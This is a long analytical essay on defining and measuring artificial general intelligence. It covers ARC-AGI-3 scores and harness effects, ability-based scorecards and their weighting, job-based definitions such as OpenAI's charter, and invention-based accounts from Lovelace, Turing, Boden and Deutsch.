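By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model that feeds it the game and keeps its notes. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

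OpenAI's figure was more widely reported. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump in two months.

A harness can inflate a model's score. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the games. It raised the model's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on a different one. ARC Prize Foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who build them. That objection is weaker against OpenAI's harness, which contains no strategy for these games and relies on features that any developer can use. The human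 players also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people. The lower score shows that Astra was much worse at deciding what to write down for itself.

Astra still took striking notes, using a shorthand it developed for the games. A plan might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identify coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely. The games require a player to discover rules that are new to it, and Astra also devised a notation for them, though neither the rules nor the notation has to be new to the world.

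In OpenAI's harness, with reasoning at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median of successful players, which is also used for the score. This run scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a run at a lower reasoning setting.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November scores of 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. These scores may come from the makers' own harnesses, since the page gives one score per model and its figure for Astra matches the run in OpenAI's harness. Many models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles in October but only 2.82% on the games.

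### Efficient with what?

Chollet's account treats efficiency as the essence of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation chose to measure that efficiency in actions, a decision it calls "opinionated", and measuring it in money instead produces a different winner.

| Resource | People | GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning, OpenAI's harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | The baseline | 51.7% fewer on average |
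| Money per game | $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for a win | About $315 |
| Energy per game | About 0.067 cents' worth, counting only the brain | Not published |
| Preparation | Evolution, childhood, schooling | Training on vast amounts of text, then further training |

The human figures for money and energy are ARC Prize's own estimates. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set if it played each once. That is about 25 times what a person was paid for an attempt. But people often failed, and at their success rate in the public games, a human solution cost about $35, so Astra's cost per game was about nine times as high. These costs don't purely measure ability, because they also depend on what people will accept for an afternoon's work and what OpenAI charges.

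A higher reasoning setting can cost less. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost about $26,000 and scored 24 points higher than its run at medium reasoning, which cost $48,000.

Limits on computing power make a large difference to scores. Entrants to the ARC-AGI-3 competition must run their systems without network access and within nine hours, which rules out using a model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 for one system under those conditions, on a different hidden set of games.

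Preparation is the hardest resource to count. Joscha Bach's two objections to current systems concerned their preparation and their use of computing power. Astra's action count leaves out preparation because it starts when the game does. Chollet's formula would partly address Bach's objections, because anything the model learned in training that bears on the games lowers its score. That information counts as priors if the starting point is the trained model, and as experience if it is the untrained network. The formula does not include computing power.

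The games can stand in for the formula only if people and machines start with about the same relevant knowledge. ARC Prize tried to ensure this by keeping most of the games secret and making them depend on very basic ideas. But it cannot check what companies train on, and the earlier puzzles showed how much practice on similar puzzles can help. The human players also had some relevant knowledge, since many had presumably played video games before.

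Still, the result counts against ARC Prize's prediction that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, and that this gap would continue to separate the two. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. Bennett wrote in 2025 that systems like GPT-4, which owe their abilities mainly to scale, "struggle with novelty and always will". He regarded the newer reasoning models as hybrids of several methods, so Astra doesn't refute him outright, but it shows that a commercial model can cope with a good deal of novelty.

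### Refining the definition or moving the goal

OpenAI presented Astra's score as the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI because the games are closed worlds. In the games, unlike in real work, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, the goal is fixed, and everything happens on a small grid. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself repeatedly.

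Defenders of this response can say that the definition has not changed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games are a small sample of human skills. Chollet argued at the launch that a true AGI would solve the games, since ordinary people can, but that doesn't mean any system that solves them is an AGI. The interest in innovation also predates Astra's success. The technical report from the spring, when every model was still below 1%, included the complaint that machines could not produce "paradigm-shifting innovation".

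A sceptic can reply that hardly anyone produces paradigm-shifting innovation. ARC Prize had called people "our only proof point of general intelligence", recruited them without regard to special ability, and set its baseline at the median of those who succeeded. If the next test requires original discoveries, nearly all of those players would fail it too. It would then test something other than the ability to learn like a human, and it would be introduced just after machines became able to learn the games that way.

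In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an ARC Prize representative suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. This rule allows any number of new tests, as long as ordinary people can pass them. A test of learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks would qualify, and it would refine the old standard. A test that only gifted inventors could pass would replace that standard, Chollet's efficient learner, with something closer to Bennett's artificial scientist.

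## Intelligence measured against human abilities and human jobs

ARC Prize compared machines with people only at learning unfamiliar games. Other researchers and companies compare them across a broad range of abilities or jobs. People are the obvious standard because they are the only widely accepted example of general intelligence, although some researchers think human intelligence is itself specialised.

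### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a "well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed over many decades. They gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as working memory. The paper adapts ten broad abilities for machines and assigns 10 points to each, so a score of 100 means AGI.

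| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
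| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.

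Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own pass marks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has five parts, including deduction (2 points), understanding what other people know (2 points) and planning (1 point). A machine earns the deduction points by matching human accuracy on a set of logic questions. In one question about what other people know, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the machine must say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

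Induction is worth 4 points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. The testers present two private sets of puzzles, both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. In each format, a machine gets no points if it does worse than the median person, 1 point if it does better, and 2 points if it reaches the top tenth. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when the puzzles were described in words. They conclude that the models' remaining difficulty was mostly with seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

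The last point is for adaptation, tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards without knowing the rule, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got no points for this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet's followers built around adaptation, but the skill makes up only about 1% of the total score here.

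Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, and hardly any human would meet this standard for AGI. Only the top tenth of people can get all 4 points for induction. The mathematics questions go as far as multivariable calculus, and the auditory ones include keeping a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes somebody who has mastered every area.

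Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Developers train a language model and then freeze it, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations. A model can appear to remember if its users keep including the earlier text in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness. It works for an afternoon of coding but becomes expensive and unreliable over weeks of work.

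In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so newer models have no official score. Astra's success at learning games suggests it might earn the adaptation point, but that would add only 1 to its total. Its memory score would depend on whether the graders counted the notes a harness keeps. Khoja, one of the paper's 33 authors, gave even odds in October 2025 that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough.

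### Weights and averages

The totals depend on how much each ability counts and how the scores are combined, and the psychological theory settles neither. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they do not know which ones matter most in a machine. People who reason well usually do well on other tests too, but that need not be true of AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the theory has a long independent history, but argues that anyone who adapts it to machines should disclose how they chose the tests and weights. It also points out that the definition leaves unclear whether an AGI must act on its own or need only answer prompts.

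*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights are not neutral. A zero for memory should lower the total more than a zero for speed, because a system can still learn and build on what it knows if it is slow, but not if it retains nothing. Reynolds suggests weights based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. But he gives memory storage only 7%, less than it had under equal weights, and his weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 despite its poor memory. He offers the numbers only as an illustration. His second proposal addresses memory more directly by teaching the system something and testing it again days later without its notes.

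Researchers can check whether the human pattern carries over to machines. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of abilities to go together, not the number of abilities someone has. He treated language models like people taking a set of tests. Among 19 models, one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies.

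In that sense the models were more "general" than people, but this is partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models specifically for reasoning. The last group contained only four models, so the fall is suggestive at best. If it is real, one ability now predicts the others less well, and borrowing weights from human data is harder to justify.

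The choice of average makes an even larger difference. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90. The geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

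Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance on every essential ability, because strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. He uses a family of averages:

M_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p)

The s values are the scores, and p controls how far high scores can compensate for low ones. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily. Fourati's measure is the average of M_p over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (the earlier total, which he used) to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

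GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because the model scored 0 for memory storage. Fourati's table gives it as 16 because he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. With a floor of one hundredth, the geometric mean would be about 39. No memory test could distinguish between systems at these two floors, and the 24% also depends on which floor is used. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, where versions of the model solved between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are in different units.

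Multiplying the scores also gives the wrong answer about some people. A deaf mathematician might score 100 on nine abilities and 0 on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would put her general intelligence at 0. The arithmetic mean of 90 is clearly closer to the truth. For a system with no lasting memory, the lower figure seems fairer, because many other abilities depend on memory, while hearing has good substitutes. Neither kind of average can make this distinction, so someone has to decide which abilities are indispensable before averaging. Someone also has to decide which clauses of the proposed definition are indispensable.

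Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not calculating a total. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Under the paper's plan, testers would give the same secret tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

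The plan came without scores for any real system, because many of the tests did not exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These abilities mostly differ from the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 strong, so a system could do well on the older list and still have large unmeasured gaps.

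A profile also shows how demanding "human level" can be. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger, because people who are good at one tend to be good at others, but it is still well below half. A machine that beats the median person on every faculty can therefore do something most people cannot.

Burnell and colleagues decided not to make creativity an eleventh faculty. Psychologists commonly say that a creative product must be both novel and of high quality, but judging the quality of something entirely new is subjective. Burnell and colleagues add that one could also argue that novelty and quality are features of intelligent behavior in general. The proposed definition reflects that view by making both part of intelligence. DeepMind's tests would cover some parts of creativity, such as producing many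 different ideas, but a system could get an excellent profile without anyone checking whether it had ever made anything new.

### General but not competent

These lists combine two questions, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, separates the two in a grid. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives examples: Deep Blue was narrow and strong, a bad chess program is narrow and weak, and an early language model such as GPT-2 was perhaps general and weak. A general system counts as "competent" when it matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as "expert" when it reaches the 90th percentile. The comparison is with skilled people because, as Todd observes, for most jobs nobody hires a random member of the public.

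In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that AGI had already arrived, since language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains the broader capacity too. He accepts that people don't work this way, since some patients who lose their words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. But in a language model, he says, language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated.

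If he is right, the proposed definition is wrong to exclude "incompetent" failures. The first language models failed constantly, in ways no competent practitioner would, yet on his account they had general intelligence. The example of a four-year-old supports his view. She can talk about anything, try anything and learn from the result, but by adult standards she is incompetent at nearly all of it. Most people would say she has general intelligence but lacks skill.

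However, breadth depends partly on competence. A program that prints random words will also respond to any request, and nobody calls it general, so a task should count towards a system's breadth only if the system performs it to some standard. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly in each of a hundred subjects. With a pass mark of 30% it covers all hundred subjects, and with a pass mark of 50% it covers none. Agüera y Arcas's claim about early models amounts to setting a low pass mark. The four-year-old also passes a low mark, since she does far better than random.

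The proposed definition can allow for this because it makes intelligence a matter of degree. Early language models would then have a little general intelligence, and later models more. A version in which any incompetent failure disqualifies a system would be harder to defend. Ben Goertzel has a different doubt about current systems. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint is about invention, and it would still apply even if Astra passed every test of breadth and competence.

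### Better than people at most paid work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, without reference to mental abilities. This is more practical than a list of faculties because customers already judge and price work. It also requires more versatility than any one person has, since nobody can do most jobs, let alone outperform others at them. The definition therefore compares a machine with a whole workforce.

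The word "most" could refer to hours worked, wages or the number of occupations, and these would give different dates for the arrival of AGI. Todd reads the charter as requiring that employers would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is much stricter than just over half. The measure also changes as machines improve. When a machine makes a service very cheap, that service may account for a smaller share of economic value, and the remaining valuable work is whatever machines still do badly.

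Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft used a more precise definition of AGI in their own dealings, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions. Profit also depends on prices and competitors. If a company gave away a brilliant system, it would make no money from it, but the system would be just as intelligent. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they didn't specify what test the panel should use.

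The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring work itself. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. An AI agent attempts each project, and its score is the percentage of projects on which reviewers judge its result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra had nearly perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's harness, so learning a small game efficiently is not enough to do a freelancer's job.

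A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is very fast, though scoring whole projects can make progress look more sudden than it is. If every project had 100 steps, one mistake ruined the result, and mistakes were independent, an agent that got each step right 96.4% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects. At 99.1% accuracy per step, it would complete about 41%. Real projects are not so simple, but the index is right to score whole projects because clients care about the finished product.

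Even if freelance projects were typical of all paid work, 41.3% would not be "most". Freelance projects are probably easier than many jobs in some ways, since the client has already decided what they want and the work can be done at a computer. In early 2026, Todd listed organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom among the things AI systems did worse than almost anyone. However, human-level performance would be below 100%, because reviewers would presumably sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work to that of a second, equally good freelancer on the same projects.

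### Work without surprises

The charter's definition would count some narrow automation as AGI. In a country where most people live by farming, engineers might build machines that plough, sow and harvest without supervision, following procedures fixed in advance. These machines would be highly autonomous and would outperform people at most of the country's economically valuable work. They would therefore be AGI by the charter's wording, although they could not cook a meal or answer a question. The wording would also cover a very large collection of narrow programs that took over most office jobs, one procedure at a time.

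The proposed definition excludes such machines because they produce nothing new. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude them, because the machines would fail nearly all ten tests. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

A defender of the charter can reply that the example could not happen in a modern economy, because jobs contain too many surprises. Payroll mostly follows rules, but problems like the mismatched transfer dates still come up. The 100-step arithmetic supports this reply. If a fixed procedure covers 99% of situations and a project involves 100 of them, only about 37% of projects will avoid a situation the designers did not foresee. A machine that outperformed people at most jobs would have to handle the other projects too, so it would need something like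 general intelligence.

This is a good reply for jobs as people do them now, but companies usually change a job when they automate it. Supermarkets put barcodes on their goods so that tills would not have to recognise them by sight. Shipping firms put cargo into standard-sized containers so that cranes could handle all of it in the same way. A firm could make every transfer between departments take effect on the first of the month so that its payroll program would not have to handle mid-month transfers. If enough of the economy changed like this, fixed procedures might do most of the paid work, with a few people handling the exceptions.

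Those people would matter more than their share of the work suggests. Somebody had to think of the barcode, and somebody has to devise a new procedure when tax law changes or a new disease attacks wheat. A machine that could also do this would no longer be following procedures fixed in advance.

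## Intelligence as invention

Some people treat the ability to devise new procedures as the mark of intelligence. On this view, skills are the products of invention, and a machine could have any number of them without being intelligent. The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added long notes. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* describes a mechanical computer, controlled by punched cards, that Babbage designed but never finished building. In her last note, Lovelace warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

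Lovelace otherwise thought very highly of the Analytical Engine. Babbage's earlier machine, the Difference Engine, could only add, and a person had to calculate the starting values for each table by hand. The Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of operations, so it could solve a formula that nobody had worked through. It could also repeat its cards, and in one of her examples three cards replaced 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. She suggested that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. She also expected mathematicians to see their subject in new ways as they rewrote it for the machine.

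Lovelace did not deny that the engine would produce things nobody had seen before. She considered giving it arbitrary rules to see what came out, but doubted that the results would be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". A piece of music from the engine would be new, but the credit would belong to whoever worked out the rules of composition and put them on the cards.

### Turing on surprise

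The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Lovelace had described the evidence available to her and had not proved anything about machines in general. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any later digital machine, including one that did originate things.

Turing then considered two other versions of Lovelace's objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or follow from well-known principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately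 sees everything that follows from it. A puzzle from later in his paper shows why that is wrong. The puzzle is to find the number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This description contains everything needed to solve it, but most people have to search before they find 81.

Turing's point about teaching is good, because a standard that gives all the credit to the teacher would leave very few original people. Surprise is a much weaker test. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The replies were all surprising, but none was clever. Surprise also depends on the observer. A teacher who has seen hundreds of pupils discover the same proof will not be surprised when another pupil does, even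 though that pupil has had a real idea.

Turing came closer to describing invention when he compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in return. In a few, a single idea grows into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. This comparison concerns what the system does with an idea rather than what the audience expected. But if intelligence required such growth, Turing's own estimate would exclude most people.

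### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, rejected Turing's reply about surprise, calling it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. In their counterexample, quoted in *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), a factory robot mistakenly fixes a spare tyre to the bumper of a Toyota Camry, and some designers see in the result the beginnings of a new type of car. Nobody would say that the robot had originated the car, since the surprise came from a hardware fault or a programmer's mistake.

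They proposed a stricter test with three conditions:

1. The system produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke of the hardware.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The second condition excludes the robot if a hardware fault caused its mistake. If a bug caused the mistake, the third condition excludes the robot, because a programmer could find the bug and explain what happened, even if only afterwards. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks distinguishes results that nobody anticipated, which are common, from results that the programmer cannot explain even in retrospect.

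The third condition refers to the designer because Lovelace's complaint was about where ideas come from. If designers can trace every step of a story to something they put into the program, the inventiveness was theirs. Selmer Bringsjord's program Brutus.1 wrote short tales of betrayal, all set in universities. One of them fooled a British book agent in an informal newspaper experiment, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007). But the program's makers knew how it worked, and Bringsjord thought it showed the limits of computers, not their creative powers.

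*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. If the system learns, they could work out which data had led to the output. Neural networks have since raised the opposite worry, that they seem to pass simply by being complicated, since their developers usually cannot explain how a network arrived at a particular paragraph. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it listed "prior GPT evidence" beside the Lovelace Test.

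Bringsjord considered this worry in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He accepted that trained networks are black boxes but denied that this is enough. The Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that astonished the experts. Bringsjord does not count the move, because Go is a finite game and we know that a method for playing it perfectly exists, even if nobody has time to carry it out. He thought a good novel would be different, since nobody has an algorithm for writing one, though he would still want to check that the machine had no stored passages of Proust.

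This reply changes the test. The third condition was about whether the designer can explain the output, but Bringsjord now also asks whether a method for the task exists in principle. This added requirement excludes too much. There are finitely many possible proofs of up to a thousand pages, and a computer could check each one if they were written in a formal language. By Bringsjord's standard, finding a proof of ordinary length would never count as original, even when a mathematician did it.

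A different problem with the original condition is that an explanation can come later. Suppose a network writes a brilliant story this year and researchers work out exactly how it did so in 2035. The network would then lose its claim to originality, even though neither it nor the story had changed. Few people would think Mozart less original if a neuroscientist explained how he composed. The designer's ignorance is some evidence that the designer did not supply the idea, but it cannot be what makes the network original.

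Riedl's own version leaves out the designer. A judge asks for a certain kind of work and adds requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each round adds one requirement, and the system's score is the average number of rounds it passes with different judges. The result need not be beautiful or better than an unskilled amateur's. Unlike the original test, this one can be passed or failed by machines, but a dull story that meets every requirement gets full marks. The test measures the ability to handle unfamiliar requests much more than the ability to originate anything.

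### What counts as new

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered more precise terms for the two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof is creative only in the psychological sense, whereas Darwin's theory of natural selection was creative in both.

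Historical creativity depends on facts outside the inventor's mind. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1997 the British government revealed that its cryptographers had found the method a few years before Diffie and Hellman. Their thinking was the same whether or not someone had found the method first. Boden therefore regards psychological creativity as more important for understanding how minds work, and the same reason favors using it to define intelligence.

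She also describes three ways of producing a new idea:

| Way | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining | Someone joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | Picturing the atom as a tiny solar system |
| Exploring | Someone finds a new possibility within accepted rules | Composing a new fugue in an established style |
| Transforming | Someone changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before | Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had thought in terms of open chains |

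AlphaGo's move was exploration, since it was a very good move within the existing rules. Transformation is the most radical of the three, and people who doubt that machines can invent usually have something like it in mind. But how radical an idea looks depends on how one describes the rules. Kekulé broke the rule if it was that carbon atoms form open chains, but if it was that atoms can join in any way their bonds allow, he explored an arrangement other chemists had neglected. *Intelligence and Competency* argues that any problem is familiar under one description and new under another. Boden's terms make the question clearer, but applying them still requires identifying the rules a system started with, which is very difficult when the system is a language model trained on much of the internet.

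As Riedl notes, Boden also requires a creative product to be valuable and surprising as well as novel, and it is not clear how to measure any of these. Requiring value excludes random text, as "desirable" does in the proposed definition. But a swindler's new fraud may be valuable as frauds go, and so count as creative, while being undesirable to nearly everyone else. An outcome can also be desirable without being creative, as a correct payslip is.

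Judging value also usually requires people. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) recounts Boden's 2010 suggestion that a program that makes art would pass a version of the Turing Test if people could not distinguish its work from a human's, or saw as much aesthetic value in it. Attempts to automate this judgment have gone badly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic measures of short stories with human ratings on eleven qualities and found correlations close to zero. Language models were also poor judges, partly because they favoured their own output.

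### Creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch gives invention an even larger role. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. He defines an explanation as an account of what exists and how and why it behaves as it does, and considers it good if it is hard to vary while still explaining the same thing. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's grief that her daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another god with another sorrow and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, cannot be changed this way and still explain winter. It also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter, which the myth does not.

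Deutsch denies that people get knowledge by extending patterns in their experience. He had seen thousands of dates beginning with 19 and none beginning with 20, but he expected the pattern to break in the year 2000 because he understood how calendars work. In his view, a program that cannot create such an understanding lacks general intelligence, no matter how many skills it has. He accepts that machines could have general intelligence in principle, since he thinks a computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thinks we still lack a theory of how people create explanations.

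Mappouras (2025) makes perhaps the best argument for an account of this kind in *Turing Test 2.0*, directing it partly at Chollet. If intelligence were only the ability to acquire skills from teachers, books and training data, useful knowledge could pass from one system to another, but the total could never grow. The total has grown enormously, so some systems must be able to create new knowledge. Mappouras defines general intelligence as a system's ability to turn information it has but cannot use into a new ability that it keeps. His example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. The intercepted messages had always contained predictable phrases, such as weather reports, but these phrases helped only once Turing saw that the codebreakers could target them.

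The argument shows that new knowledge has to come from somewhere, but not that every intelligent individual produces some, since the total would grow even if only one person in a million did. Natural selection has also produced many useful designs without a teacher, yet few people would call it generally intelligent.

Another weakness of Mappouras's definition is that brute force can satisfy it. A computer that tries each of 10,000 stored numbers on a lock, and saves the one that works, has turned information it could not use into a lasting ability. Its only help was pass-or-fail feedback, which his rules allow. Deutsch's definition handles this case better, because the computer has no explanation of how the lock works and would have to start again with the next lock.

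Deutsch's definition is very hard to apply. He says himself that behavior cannot show whether something meets it, because a brain cut off from its senses and muscles could still be creating explanations. And when a machine does produce something new, a critic can always say that it only recombined its training data. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* argues that even correct solutions to open mathematical problems are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. That may be right, since a system could be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless elsewhere. But a critic who appeals to recombination should explain what would count as more than that, and Boden would say that combining familiar ideas is one of the ways people are creative.

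### Nurses and drivers

The main objection to all these views is that most intelligent behavior is not inventive. A competent nurse spends her shift checking doses, changing dressings and noticing that a patient looks worse than he did an hour ago. Other people devised nearly all the methods she uses. A good driver may go thirty years without a notable new idea about driving. It would be strange to say that neither of them shows any intelligence.

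Expertise strengthens the objection to measuring intelligence by novelty. *Intelligence and Competency* cites a 1973 study by Simon and Chase, according to which chess mastery consists largely of recognising some 50,000 to 100,000 stored patterns. A master who recognises a position and plays the right move at once has done nothing new, while a beginner has to work out the move. If novelty were the measure, the beginner would show more intelligence. Psychologists avoid this result by counting both fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the use of acquired knowledge.

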